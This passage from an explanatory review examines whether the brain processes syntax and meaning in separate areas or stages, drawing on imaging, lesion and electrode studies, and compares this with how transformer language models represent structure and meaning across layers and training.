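# Separate brain circuits and stages for syntax and meaning, and how far they describe language models

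## Syntax, meaning and the three comparisons between brains and language models

To understand a sentence, a person has to know what its words mean and how the language lets them combine. Linguists call these two kinds of knowledge semantics and syntax, and for about fifty years neuroscientists have disagreed over whether the brain also keeps them separate. Some hold that the brain processes syntax in its own area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and at its own time within the fraction of a second after a person hears or reads a word. Others find that a single network processes structure and meaning together throughout. The dispute extended to large language models, computer programs that learn from huge quantities of text, when they began to produce fluent, grammatical prose. A language model has parts, carries out its operations in a fixed order, and acquires its abilities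 gradually. The same is loosely true of a person, which has encouraged researchers to apply conclusions about brains to models and vice versa. How far they can do so depends on which feature of the brain they compare with which feature of the model.

### Structure, word meaning and combined meaning

Syntax is the set of rules and relations that govern the form and arrangement of words in a sentence. Some languages have strict word order, while others order words more freely and mark each word's role with prefixes and suffixes (Fedorenko, 2025, *Neuroscience of Syntax*).

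The classic argument that syntax differs from meaning comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957). "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are both nonsense, but any English speaker accepts only the first as grammatical. Chomsky observed that speakers also remember the first more easily and read it with normal sentence intonation, but read the second with a falling tone on every word, as they would a list. He concluded that grammar is independent of meaning. That is a claim about what makes a sentence grammatical, and it would hold even if the brain used the same cells to process grammar and meaning.

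Chomsky also concluded that probabilistic models offer no particular insight into basic problems of syntax, since presumably neither string had ever occurred in English. This conclusion has held up less well, because language models learn by estimating probabilities and can still follow grammatical rules in nonsense sentences. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes tests in which models continue "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair" with the correct "sleep" rather than "sleeps".

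Chomsky's sentence still uses real words. To remove their meanings, experimenters use Jabberwocky sentences, which keep the grammatical frame but replace the content words with invented ones. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) gives the example "The flumpy blork was clooding in the meaves". A reader doesn't know what a blork is, but can tell that there was one of it, that it was flumpy, and that it was doing something in more than one meave. The frame therefore carries some meaning, so a brain response to such a sentence isn't necessarily a response to syntax alone.

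Meaning can be divided into lexical semantics, the learned meanings of single words, and combinatorial semantics, the meaning a phrase or sentence has beyond that of its individual words. "The boy kissed the girl" and "the girl kissed the boy" contain the same words, so their lexical semantics is the same. They also share a syntactic pattern of noun phrase, verb, noun phrase. They differ in who kissed whom, which depends on how the words are combined. A listener can't recover these roles from word order alone. *Syntax*, an introduction to syntactic theory for cognitive scientists, compares "Anson bit Lilly" with "Lilly was bitten". Lilly is the one bitten in both sentences, although her name comes after the verb in the first and before it in the second.

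These distinctions are hard to build into an experiment. The linguist Liina Pylkkänen (2019), in *The neural basis of combinatory syntax and semantics*, contrasts "Sally baked the black beans" with "Sally baked the beans black". In the first sentence the beans were already black, and in the second the baking made them so. Moving one word changed both the structure and the meaning, as usually happens in natural language. Experimenters can vary meaning while holding structure constant by swapping a word, but they can rarely vary structure while holding meaning constant. They usually try to get around this by presenting invented words, but Pylkkänen warns that people may process those quite differently from ordinary language. Much of the evidence on "syntax in the brain" is open to the objection that the more structured sentence also had more combinatorial meaning.

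"Semantics" can also mean general knowledge of the world, such as what a person learns from a picture. Mahowald and colleagues treat this as a separate ability that supports language use but isn't specific to language. The question about separate circuits is about the meaning that words and sentences convey.

### Where the language areas lie

Seen from the left with the forehead to the left, the brain has a deep groove that runs backwards from near the temple to a point above and behind the ear. The frontal lobe lies above the front of this groove, and the temporal lobe lies below it, like the thumb of a boxing glove. The inferior frontal gyrus is the lowest ridge on the outer side of the frontal lobe, just above the groove. The anterior temporal lobe is the tip of the thumb, pointing towards the eye. The posterior temporal lobe is the base of the thumb, around and behind the ear.

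Broca's area is in the rear part of the left inferior frontal gyrus. It is named after Paul Broca, a nineteenth-century physician who found damage there at the autopsy of a patient who could say only the syllable "tan". Researchers have since drawn its borders in many different ways, so two papers on Broca's area can describe different tissue. Several theories of syntax place syntactic processing in "Broca's area", while Fedorenko and colleagues use the name only for a region that plans the movements of speech. They find that nearby areas respond to language itself. The term "inferior frontal gyrus" specifies a location without implying a function.

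The language network consists of connected frontal and temporal areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond selectively to language. Fedorenko's laboratory finds it in each volunteer with a few minutes of brain scanning. The volunteer reads or hears sentences and then strings of pronounceable non-words, and the researchers mark the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences. A map from 806 such scans shows five core areas: two in the inferior frontal gyrus, one in the ridge above it, and two in the temporal lobe, one anterior and one posterior. Their exact position and shape vary so much from person to person that averaging brains together blurs them into neighbouring areas. The network responds at least twice as strongly to language as to any non-linguistic task the group tried, including music, arithmetic and recognising faces.

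Sentences differ from strings of non-words in both structure and meaning, so comparing brain responses to the two can locate the language network but can't show whether separate parts of it handle syntax and meaning. Several accounts do propose a separate area for syntax.

### What each method measures

Claims about the language areas rest on a few methods with very different strengths. The resolutions below follow Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*.

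| Method | What researchers observe | Place | Time | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | Millimetres | Seconds | No |
| Scalp EEG | Voltages from large groups of neurons, through the skull | Centimetres, with an uncertain source | Milliseconds | No |
| Electrodes inside the skull | Voltages on or within the brain | Millimetres, where electrodes happen to be | Under a millisecond | Not from recording; electrical stimulation can disturb a function |
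| Lesion studies | Abilities that patients lose after brain damage | The extent of the damage | None within a sentence | Yes, with reservations |

The blood-oxygen signal in functional MRI peaks six to eight seconds after the neural activity behind it. According to Pylkkänen, the brain goes through dozens of processing stages in a few hundred milliseconds, so functional MRI can reveal very little about their order. EEG can track that order. Researchers average the scalp signal over many presentations of similar words, which cancels unrelated activity and leaves an event-related potential (ERP), the typical electrical response to that kind of event. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the accompanying magnetic fields with similar timing and somewhat better localisation. Electrodes inside the skull have good timing and localisation, but surgeons place them only in patients who need them for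 treatment, usually for epilepsy, and only where the treatment requires them.

Lesions can show that a function depends on particular brain tissue, but researchers can't choose where they occur. Strokes follow blood vessels, and *Metabolic lesion-deficit mapping of human cognition* warns that this pattern distorts maps drawn from stroke patients with conventional statistics. Damage also often spans several neighbouring areas. Fedorenko and colleagues note that patients have seldom had their language areas mapped before the injury, so researchers can't tell exactly which of those areas it damaged.

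### Double dissociation

In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs function A but not B, and damage to another part impairs B but not A. For example, patients with damage to one area might understand single words but be unable to work out who kissed whom, while patients with damage elsewhere have lost word meanings but still handle sentence structure. The first group alone would show a dissociation, but perhaps only because the sentence test is harder and any damage would show up there first. Difficulty cannot explain the results of both groups. In the textbook case, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023) also uses, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area in the posterior temporal lobe impairs comprehension.

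Activation alone cannot establish this pattern, because a region may be active during a task that does not need it. Fedorenko and colleagues give the example of judging the meaning of pictures. This produces some response in the language network, yet patients with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, perform such a task without impairment, so the response in healthy people seems to be a by-product. To show that an area contributes, researchers have to interfere with it and observe a change in behaviour. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques, states this requirement for any claim linking a brain region to a function.

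Imaging studies can find something like a double dissociation, in which one area responds more to syntax than to word meaning and another does the opposite. Showing even this takes more evidence than studies usually provide. The analysis has to compare the two areas directly, because the difference between them may not be significant even if one responds significantly to syntax and the other does not. Fedorenko and colleagues also ask that the areas be located in each participant individually and that the result be replicated in new participants. A result that met all these requirements would show that the two areas respond differently, but not that understanding depends on either.

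Lesion evidence also has limits. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023) cautions that even if damage to one area is enough to impair syntax, damage elsewhere might impair it too. A double dissociation also does not prove that the brain contains two self-contained modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites older work in which double dissociations arose in distributed systems, including simple artificial neural networks, that had no separable components in any strong sense.

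### How a transformer language model works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of artificial neural network. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers (12 in that version), and each layer revises every vector. A token's vector at a given layer is the model's representation of that token there. This representation starts out much the same wherever the token occurs, but comes to depend on the surrounding text as the layers revise it.

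Attention adds context to each token's vector. Mahowald and colleagues use the example "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table". To predict "are" after "cabinet", the model needs the information that "keys", several tokens back, is plural. For each token, an attention step scores every earlier token by how well two lists of numbers derived from their vectors match. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, takes a weighted sum of information from the earlier tokens, and adds the result to the current token's vector. If the weight on "keys" is high, the information that it is plural can reach the vector used to predict the verb. Each layer runs many attention steps in parallel, known as attention heads, which can draw on different tokens. After attention, the layer transforms each vector separately.

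After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares this prediction with the token that did come, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (weights) to make that token more probable next time. The measure of error is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Nobody gives the model rules of grammar or definitions of words. It learns whatever it does about them because doing so lowers the error. Some models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, instead learn to fill in blanked-out words, and their attention runs in both directions.

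### The three comparisons

One comparison matches brain areas with model parts. Mahowald and colleagues remark that neither language models nor the language network show clear spatial segregation of syntax and semantics. Fedorenko infers that a robust language system does not need such segregation, because in modern models the same units process word meanings and build sentence representations. This is a sound argument about what is possible, but it does not show how the brain works, and it depends on what counts as a part. A unit's position within a layer has no significance, because an engineer could shuffle the units, rearrange their connections to match, and get the same output. Two functions can also share every unit and remain separable. If the sum of two units' activity carried a noun's number and the difference carried its meaning, both units would serve both functions, yet a researcher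 could erase one function and leave the other intact. The sum and the difference are directions in the space of possible activity, and a set of such directions defines a subspace, which has no obvious counterpart on a map of the cortex. Researchers can damage models at will, which is a great advantage for this comparison. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) applies the logic of lesion studies to an artificial network, and researchers call the same procedure ablation when they apply it to language models.

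Another comparison is between processing time in the brain and layer depth in the model. Because layers run in a fixed order, we can ask whether structure appears in lower layers than meaning does, and whether that order resembles the order of events in the brain after a word arrives. The match is loose because a listener receives words one after another over several seconds, while a transformer reading a finished text can process all its tokens together at each layer. Also, nothing flows from a higher layer back to a lower one within a single pass, whereas connections between cortical regions run in both directions, as Zhang and colleagues stress.

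The last comparison is between human development and model training. Children acquire words and grammar over years, while a model acquires its abilities over many rounds of adjustment, so researchers can save copies of it during training and test what each copy can do. Children and models learn from very different material. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for models trained on modest amounts of text, set limits of 10 million and 100 million words, which they considered to be in the range that a ten-year-old has heard. The best current models train on vastly more, but a child can also connect words with people, objects and purposes.

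Claims that syntax or meaning comes "first" can refer to either processing or learning, and the two are easily confused. A processing stage is a step in understanding one sentence, and in a person it lasts a fraction of a second. A learning stage is a period in a child's development or a model's training during which some ability appears. The order of one implies nothing about the order of the other. A child may know dozens of words before combining any two of them, but as an adult may still register that a word is a noun before retrieving its meaning, as one well-known model of comprehension proposes. A language model's layers run in the same order throughout training, regardless of the order in which its abilities develop. If a model masters verb agreement early in training, that does not reveal which layer computes it, and an ability that becomes visible only in the upper layers may have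 been among the first to develop.

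## Whether brain imaging finds separate areas for syntax and meaning

Neuroscientists who think the brain has a separate area for syntax disagree about where it is. Some place it in the inferior frontal gyrus, others in the posterior or anterior temporal lobe, and some propose several such areas. *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings* (Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues, 2020) cites this disagreement as one reason to doubt that any such area exists. The disagreement might also mean that the usual methods are not precise enough to find it. Four anatomical accounts have shaped the debate, and they differ enough for functional MRI to test some of their predictions.

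### Four accounts of the anatomy

The accounts refer to parts of the inferior frontal gyrus, which anatomists divide, from back to front, into the pars opercularis, the pars triangularis and the pars orbitalis. These correspond roughly to areas 44, 45 and 47 in Korbinian Brodmann's numbering, which is based on how cells are arranged in the cortex. Most authors count areas 44 and 45 as Broca's area, according to Hagoort (2006), who asks whether Broca's area is a real unit of the brain or mind. In the temporal lobe, the superior temporal gyrus is the uppermost ridge, the middle temporal gyrus is the ridge below it, and the superior temporal sulcus is the groove between them.

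Angela Friederici assigns the building of sentence structure to the pars opercularis. In an early version of her model, Friederici (2002) proposed that temporal areas identify words and their categories, while frontal areas build relations between them. Within area 44, she distinguished a lower tip that builds local phrases from a larger portion that helps to hold syntactic structure in memory. She then linked syntax with the anterior part of the superior temporal gyrus. In later versions, she emphasises a bundle of nerve fibres connecting area 44 with the posterior temporal lobe, and treats the two ends of this bundle as the core circuit for syntax. She assigns word meaning to the pars triangularis and the middle temporal gyrus, and proposes that the superior temporal gyrus combines syntactic information with meaning. She also proposes that the brain builds structure before it processes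 meaning, a claim about timing that functional MRI can hardly test.

Peter Hagoort's central idea is unification, the assembly of stored pieces into larger wholes. On his account, the posterior middle temporal gyrus supplies each word with a small syntactic frame. The frame for "bake", for example, would have places for someone who bakes and something baked. The inferior frontal gyrus then joins the frames. It also joins pieces of sound and pieces of meaning, with a different part of the gyrus leading in each case. Wang, Wagley and colleagues (2024), in *Syntactic and semantic specialization in 9- to 10-year-old children*, summarise the division as sound in the pars opercularis, syntax in the pars triangularis and meaning in the pars orbitalis. Hagoort and Friederici agree that frontal cortex builds structure, but they place syntax in different, neighbouring parts of it.

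William Matchin and Gregory Hickok argue in *The Cortical Organization of Syntax* (2020) that the main area for hierarchical structure, the nesting of phrases within phrases, is in the posterior middle temporal gyrus. They start from a lexicalised view of syntax, on which a speaker's knowledge of words already includes most of the knowledge of how they combine. In their account, frontal cortex turns the hierarchy into a sequence of words and endings, which matters mainly for speaking. Frontal damage should therefore impair grammar more in speaking than in comprehension, and *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia* (2023), a study of patients, reports that pattern.

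In Evelina Fedorenko's account, no brain area is reserved for syntax. All the core areas of the language network respond to word meanings, structure and combined meaning, differing only in degree. She and her colleagues draw partly on evidence from outside neuroscience. Much grammatical knowledge concerns particular words. For example, English speakers accept "gave the museum a painting" but not "donated the museum a painting". People also store whole phrases such as "give me a break", and those who know more words tend to be better at grammar, even after researchers allow for general intelligence. These findings make separate areas for syntax and meaning less likely but don't rule them out, because different areas could handle two kinds of knowledge that constantly depend on each other.

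### An experiment that could tell the accounts apart

In *Cortical representation of the constituent structure of sentences*, Pallier, Devauchelle and Dehaene (2011) devised an experiment that bears on all four accounts. A constituent is a group of words that forms a complete phrase, such as "Mary's father", and it can be part of a larger constituent, such as "Mary's father's car". The researchers reasoned that a larger constituent needs more active neurons to represent it, so activity in an area that builds constituents should increase with constituent size.

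They started with a simple model in which activity rises by one unit each time a new word fits into the current constituent, and drops back when a word doesn't fit. If the first word of a constituent counts as one unit, a constituent of *n* words produces activity of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to *n*, with an average of (*n* + 1)/2. A list of unrelated words therefore averages 1 unit, a series of two-word phrases 1.5, and a twelve-word sentence 6.5. The model also predicts a later response to longer constituents, because their activity is concentrated towards the end.

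Every stimulus had twelve words, which appeared on a screen one at a time for 300 milliseconds each. The stimuli differed in the length of their coherent chunks. In one condition the words were unrelated, in others they were divided into chunks of two, three, four or six words, and in the last they formed a single sentence. The experiment was in French, but the paper gives English equivalents. A six-word chunk might be "the mouse that eats our cheese", followed by another six-word chunk from a different sentence. The full sentences were like "I believe that you should accept the proposal of your new associate".

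A Jabberwocky version of each condition replaced the content words with invented ones, keeping only the grammatical words and the endings, as in "I tosieve that you should begept the tropufal of your tew viroate". This removed most of the meaning and also a difference in predictability between the conditions. In real text, longer chunks are more predictable because a word is easier to predict from the previous word inside a phrase than across the boundary between two phrases. An invented word is practically unpredictable wherever it occurs.

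The design separates three kinds of processing. An area that retrieves word meanings should respond more to real words than to invented ones at every chunk length. An area that builds syntactic structure should respond more as chunks get longer, even with invented words. An area that processes combined meaning should also respond more as chunks get longer, but the increase should be steeper for real words, because combined meaning grows with chunk length mostly when the words are real. In *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, Shain, Kean and colleagues (2024) point out that an area may or may not do each of these three things, which gives eight possible response profiles. The table below shows the most relevant ones, and its last column gives the area expected to show each profile under each account.

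| What the area processes | Response as chunks get longer | Where to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax alone | Same increase for real and invented words, from the same level | Pars opercularis (Friederici); pars triangularis (Hagoort) |
| Syntax and word meaning | Same increase for both, but real words always higher | Posterior middle temporal gyrus (Matchin and Hickok) |
| Word meaning and combined meaning, without syntax | Increase for real words only | Pars orbitalis (Hagoort) |
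| All three | Increase for both, steeper for real words | Every core language area (Fedorenko) |

### What the 2011 experiment found

Twenty native French speakers read the real words and another twenty read the Jabberwocky. To keep their attention, the researchers occasionally inserted a sentence telling them to press a button, and participants did so 96.8 per cent of the time. On a memory test of the words, one group scored 60 per cent and the other 59, where guessing would give 50. The similar scores suggest that neither group stopped reading.

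With real words, activity increased with chunk length in six left-hemisphere regions, two in the inferior frontal gyrus and four along the superior temporal sulcus. With Jabberwocky, it increased in three of them: the pars orbitalis, the pars triangularis and the posterior superior temporal sulcus. Of these three, only the pars orbitalis passed the stricter statistical threshold the researchers used for real words.

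In those three regions, the increase was no steeper for real words than for invented ones. In the other three (the tip of the temporal lobe, the anterior superior temporal sulcus and the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes), activity increased with chunk length only when the words were real. Pallier and colleagues concluded that frontal and posterior temporal areas can derive an abstract syntactic frame from grammatical words and endings alone. The other temporal areas would then attach word meanings to the frame.

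This result fits none of the anatomical accounts well, although it looks like a double dissociation in imaging and many later papers cited it as evidence for a syntax circuit. The frontal peaks were further forward than Friederici's theory requires. The peak in the pars triangularis had an 80 per cent probability of lying in area 45 and a 20 per cent probability of lying in area 44. The clearest response to Jabberwocky came from the pars orbitalis, which Hagoort associates with meaning. Pallier and colleagues also argued that Hagoort's account can't easily explain any response to Jabberwocky structure, because nobody has a stored syntactic frame for "tosieve".

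The accumulation model did only moderately well. In most regions activity rose with the logarithm of chunk length, so going from six words to twelve added about as much as going from three to six, possibly because later words in a phrase are easier to predict and each adds less activity. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because then unrelated words, which are the least predictable, should have produced the most activity. The model also predicted that the response to a full sentence would come 0.56 seconds later than the response to a word list. The measured delay was 0.6 seconds in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, 1.0 in the pars triangularis and 1.4 in the anterior superior temporal sulcus, with wide margins of error. These are delays in the blood-oxygen response over a whole stimulus, so they don't show the order of processing stages within a word.

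A further control used chunks of words that are contiguous in a sentence but don't form a phrase, such as "new car are very". The posterior and anterior superior temporal sulcus and the pars orbitalis responded less to these chunks than to phrases of the same length, and the pars triangularis responded marginally less. This suggested that these regions respond to phrases and not just to familiar sequences of words.

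### Repeating the experiment within individuals

Shain and colleagues objected to three features of the 2011 study. Different people had read the real words and the Jabberwocky, so a difference between the two conditions, or the lack of one, might reflect differences between the people. The researchers had also used the same data to choose the regions and to measure their responses. This is circular, because chance fluctuations that help a region to be chosen also inflate the effect measured there. Finally, they had averaged activity across brains, which blurs the language areas into their neighbours and can hide a real effect. This matters because the claim of separate circuits depended on the 2011 study not finding certain effects, such as a response to Jabberwocky structure in the anterior temporal lobe.

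The new study consisted of three experiments in English, with 15, 40 and 20 participants. One person took part in two of them, so the 75 data sets came from 74 people. Each participant first did the short task that locates the language network. The smallest blocks of brain tissue that the scanner can measure are called voxels. Within each of six broad zones, the researchers selected the tenth of the voxels that responded most strongly to language in that person. They then used separate data to measure how those voxels responded to the chunks.

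Experiment 1 repeated most of the real-word conditions. In Experiment 2, the main test, the same participants read real-word chunks of all six lengths and Jabberwocky chunks of one, four and twelve words. It also included chunks that cut across phrases. Experiment 3 extended the stimuli to 24 and 30 words. These stimuli were built from pieces of natural text, and 86.5 per cent of the pieces were not complete phrases.

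The three experiments closely replicated the basic finding of 2011, but not the separation into two circuits. In all three, activity increased with the length of real-word chunks in every region, and the increase levelled off at longer lengths, as it had in 2011.

| Region | Pallier and colleagues, 2011 | Shain and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior frontal | Same increase for real and invented words | Increase for both, steeper for real words |
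| Anterior temporal | Increase for real words only | Increase for both, steeper for real words |
| Posterior temporal | Same increase for real and invented words | Same increase for both, but a higher response to real words |
| Temporal-parietal junction (angular gyrus) | Increase for real words only | Increase for real words only |

An area that handles only syntax should respond identically to real words and Jabberwocky, but no language region did. The frontal areas, traditionally thought to handle syntax, increased their response to growing structure more steeply when it also had a meaning. The anterior temporal area responded to structure even without word meanings, which the 2011 study had failed to detect. In a sixth region, in the middle frontal gyrus, the response also rose more steeply for real words. This difference was about as large as in the other regions but was not statistically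 significant.

The posterior temporal area was an exception. The difference between its two slopes was close to zero, and significantly smaller than the corresponding difference in either inferior frontal area. A claim of specialisation needs this kind of direct comparison between areas, and Shain and colleagues believe this is the first clear difference between whole regions of the language network found with areas located separately in each person. The result fits Matchin and Hickok's account. However, the area still responded much more to real words, so the result does not make it a syntax area. It apparently registers words and structure but does no additional processing when the structure adds up to a meaning. One explanation is that it identifies words and their grammatical relations and passes the result to other areas, which work out the meaning.

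The angular gyrus is the other exception, and it did behave as the 2011 study reported. But it may not belong to the language network. It responds to pictures and videos of meaningful events at least as strongly as to sentences, and its activity during language tasks often falls below its resting level. Its activity is also only weakly correlated with that of the other language areas. *The internal architecture of language*, a summary from Fedorenko's laboratory (EvLab), describes it as consistently separate from the rest, and the group has begun to exclude it from the network. Excluding it risks circularity too, because a network will look uniform if researchers remove the parts that behave differently. But the weak correlations are independent evidence for the exclusion, since researchers can calculate them without comparing syntax with meaning. The angular gyrus seems to show a separation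 between language and general knowledge of events, rather than between syntax and sentence meaning.

### Whether the method favoured overlap

A reviewer of the 2024 study suggested that its method of locating the language areas might have produced the overlap. Sentences differ from non-words in word meaning, structure and combined meaning, so the voxels with the largest difference in response might be those that process all three. Shain and colleagues replied that a syntax area would also respond much more to a sentence than to a list of non-words, and should therefore pass the test too. Earlier work from the same laboratory had also looked for areas using narrower comparisons, such as Jabberwocky against non-words, and found that voxels that responded to one comparison tended to respond to the others. When Shain and colleagues reanalysed their data with the group regions from 2011, the effects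 were weaker, but the inferior frontal gyrus still did not show the pattern expected of a syntax area. This check is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on the disputed method.

The use of Jabberwocky is harder to defend. If its structure is harder to work out than that of real sentences, readers may build less of it, and the response will increase less steeply even in an area that processes only syntax. Real verbs and nouns carry information about the phrases they can appear in, while a nonword like "tosieve" carries very little. Shain and colleagues accept that they can't exclude this, but they note that the posterior temporal area responded as strongly to Jabberwocky structure as to real structure, so readers must have recovered much of it. That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because an area that identifies simple grammatical relations might be less affected by the difficulty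 than one that builds the structure of the whole sentence.

It is also unclear whether phrases matter as such. In the 2024 study, activity increased with chunk length at least as much when the chunks cut across phrases, except in the angular gyrus. In the 2011 study, such chunks produced less activity than proper phrases of the same length. These findings could both be true if breaking up phrases lowers the response but an extra related word still raises it. Either way, the length effect can't purely reflect the number of words in a phrase.

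Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, offer a possible explanation. They swapped neighbouring words in twelve-word sentences up to seven times, which made the grammar steadily worse but kept related words close together. They measured how related two nearby words were by their pointwise mutual information, log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))], which is high if the words occur together more often than by chance. Across two experiments with 47 participants, even seven swaps did not reduce the language network's response. When they scrambled sentences to keep related words apart, the response fell to the level for a list of unrelated words.

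This counts against the idea that the network mainly checks word order against the rules of grammar. The network seems to respond whenever it can combine nearby words. But "tasty" and "apple" fit together both in grammar, as an adjective and a noun, and in meaning, as a property and a thing that can have it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the combination is syntactic, semantic or both.

### Three more ways of comparing syntax with word meaning

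Fedorenko and colleagues had earlier tried three tasks that other researchers had used to argue for a syntax area, because any single type of stimulus can have peculiarities. They located the language network separately in each participant, as in the later study.

In one experiment, participants encountered sentences with either a word whose meaning did not fit or a grammatical error. A second relied on the fact that neural activity declines when a stimulus repeats some property and recovers when that property changes. Participants read pairs of sentences that differed only in their words or only in their structure. For example, "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver was thanked by the nurse" share their content words and meaning but differ in structure. If an area's activity recovers for such a pair, the area must register structure. The third experiment also used pairs of this kind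 and asked participants whether the two sentences meant the same thing.

Both the word-meaning and the syntactic conditions produced strong responses throughout the language network. Some regions responded more strongly to word meaning than to syntax, but no region responded more strongly to syntax, and neither did the smaller sets of voxels examined within the regions. The 2024 posterior temporal result is compatible with this. That area showed little extra response to combined meaning, but it was sensitive to the meanings of words, which the three earlier experiments compared with syntax.

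These experiments also help explain why other studies had found syntax areas. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, many of those studies used only one task, and some never measured the response to word meaning. Others found an effect in one area and none in another but did not test the difference. Readers can often correct a grammatical error such as "they runs" by assuming a slip, but a word with the wrong meaning has no obvious correction, so extra activity for the grammatical error might come from correcting it. Some reported effects also lay outside the language network, in the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to almost any difficult or unexpected event. Parts of this network lie right next to the language areas, so it is easy to confuse the two on an averaged map.

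### Patterns instead of averages

The studies so far mostly compared average levels of activity, which can miss differences in where the activity occurs within a region. For example, if syntax activated the left half of a region and meaning activated the right half equally strongly, the region's average would be the same for both. Multi-voxel pattern analysis instead compares patterns of activity across voxels, and Wang and colleagues used it to look for specialisation in 64 children aged nine and ten.

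The children listened to short sentences and judged either whether they sounded right, with errors such as "He dropping one book", or whether they made sense, with oddities such as "They are bouncing one paper". For each child, the researchers selected the 250 voxels that responded most strongly to sentences in each of four left-hemisphere regions. The children did each task in two scanning runs, and the researchers correlated the response patterns between runs of the same task and between runs of different tasks. A higher correlation within a task than between tasks means that the region responds distinctively to that task. A region specialised for syntax would show this for the grammar task only.

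In the middle temporal gyrus, the superior temporal gyrus and the pars triangularis, the patterns were distinctive for both tasks. The conventional comparison of activity had found no difference between the tasks for correct sentences. Pattern analysis can therefore detect differences that averages miss, and a region that responds to both tasks doesn't necessarily respond to them in the same way. However, the patterns might reflect the different questions the children were answering as much as any difference between syntax and meaning.

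The pars opercularis was the only region that showed signs of specialisation. For sentences with errors, its pattern was distinctive for the grammar task (p = 0.021 after correction for multiple tests) but not for the meaning task. For correct sentences, it was not distinctive for either. The direct comparison between the grammar and meaning correlations, which a claim of specialisation needs, was not significant (p = 0.174). The evidence for syntactic specialisation is therefore weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call it strong and in line with Friederici's theory.

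The grammatical errors were also much harder to recognise. Children caught 73 per cent of them, taking 3.6 seconds to answer, compared with 91 per cent and 1.8 seconds for the sentences that made no sense. A region involved in effort or in reaching a decision could therefore produce the same result. Specialisation also did not simply increase with age. The same team had found a middle temporal region specialised for meaning in children aged five to six and seven to eight, but at nine to ten this region was equally sensitive to grammar and meaning.

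### Difficult syntax and the control of meaning

The pars opercularis also appears in a much larger set of studies. In *Syntactic processing engages the semantic control network*, Chang, Jefferies and Jackson (2026) combined the locations of activity from 66 experiments on syntax and 82 on meaning to find where more studies agreed than chance would predict. They distinguish stored knowledge of meaning from semantic control, which selects the knowledge relevant to the situation. To understand "bank" in a sentence about rivers, for example, a reader must ignore what they know about money. All the experiments compared a more demanding condition with an easier one, such as a complex sentence with a simple one or an ambiguous word with an unambiguous one. The researchers left out comparisons between real sentences and Jabberwocky because those change structure and meaning together.

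Difficult syntax activated much of the semantic control network. Of the voxels that responded consistently to it, 33.1 per cent were in that network alone, 20.6 per cent were in areas it shares with the multiple-demand network, 19.4 per cent were in the multiple-demand network alone, and 12.7 per cent were in other areas associated with meaning. The anterior temporal lobe, which many researchers regard as a centre for stored meaning, did not respond reliably to difficult syntax.

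In one small area of the semantic control network, syntax produced more consistent activity than meaning. This area was in the pars opercularis and measured 32 cubic millimetres. The area where meaning produced more consistent activity was further forward, in the pars triangularis, and measured 1,944 cubic millimetres. The part of the left frontal lobe that responded to both measured 12,328 cubic millimetres.

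This result fits Friederici's theory, which puts syntax in this area, and the children's data led to the same place. But both findings come from comparisons in which the syntax was hard. Forty per cent of the syntax voxels in the 2026 analysis fell within the multiple-demand network, and Chang and colleagues suggest that the areas with extra involvement in syntax belong to it. In 2002 Friederici cited a German experiment in which area 44 responded to the distance over which a reader had to remember a noun phrase, not to the complexity of the word order. So the pars opercularis may help people with difficult sentences without being where they build the structure of easy ones.

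The 2026 analysis can't settle that, because it measures "syntactic control" by comparing complex sentences with simple ones, and would miss any process that is equally active in both. It also combines peak locations from studies that averaged their participants' brains, so it has the same difficulty separating neighbouring areas that Shain and colleagues found in the 2011 study. It shows that difficult syntax and difficult meaning tend to activate the same parts of the cortex, but not that they activate the same tissue in any one person.

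### Why separation could still exist inside a voxel

Even the studies of individuals combine the activity of many neurons in each measurement. On the newer of the two scanners that Shain and colleagues used, each voxel was a two-millimetre cube containing well over a hundred thousand neurons. The researchers then blurred the images slightly to reduce noise and averaged the selected voxels in each region. If half the neurons in a voxel responded only to structure and the other half only to word meaning, the total activity in every condition of the experiment would be the same as if every neuron responded to both, half as strongly. Functional MRI therefore can't distinguish a complete separation from a complete mixture within a voxel.

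Pattern analysis helps if the proportions of the two kinds of neuron vary from one voxel to the next, since some voxels will then respond more to structure and others more to meaning. If the two kinds are evenly mixed, every voxel will look alike and the analysis will find nothing. Blood vessels make differences harder to detect because they spread the oxygen signal beyond the neurons that caused it.

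The imaging evidence therefore counts most strongly against theories that give syntax an entire region to itself, as Friederici and others have proposed. It is much weaker evidence against specialization in small groups of neurons. For example, *Multiple dimensions of syntactic structure* (Murphy et al., 2024) used electrodes inside the skull and reported sparsely interwoven sites in the posterior temporal lobe that responded to different kinds of grammatical relation.

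## What electrodes inside the brain show at a finer scale

Researchers have to record from smaller pieces of cortex to find out whether neurons for structure and neurons for meaning lie side by side within a voxel. They do this with electrodes that surgeons have placed on or in a patient's brain. These electrodes vary in how much tissue they record from.

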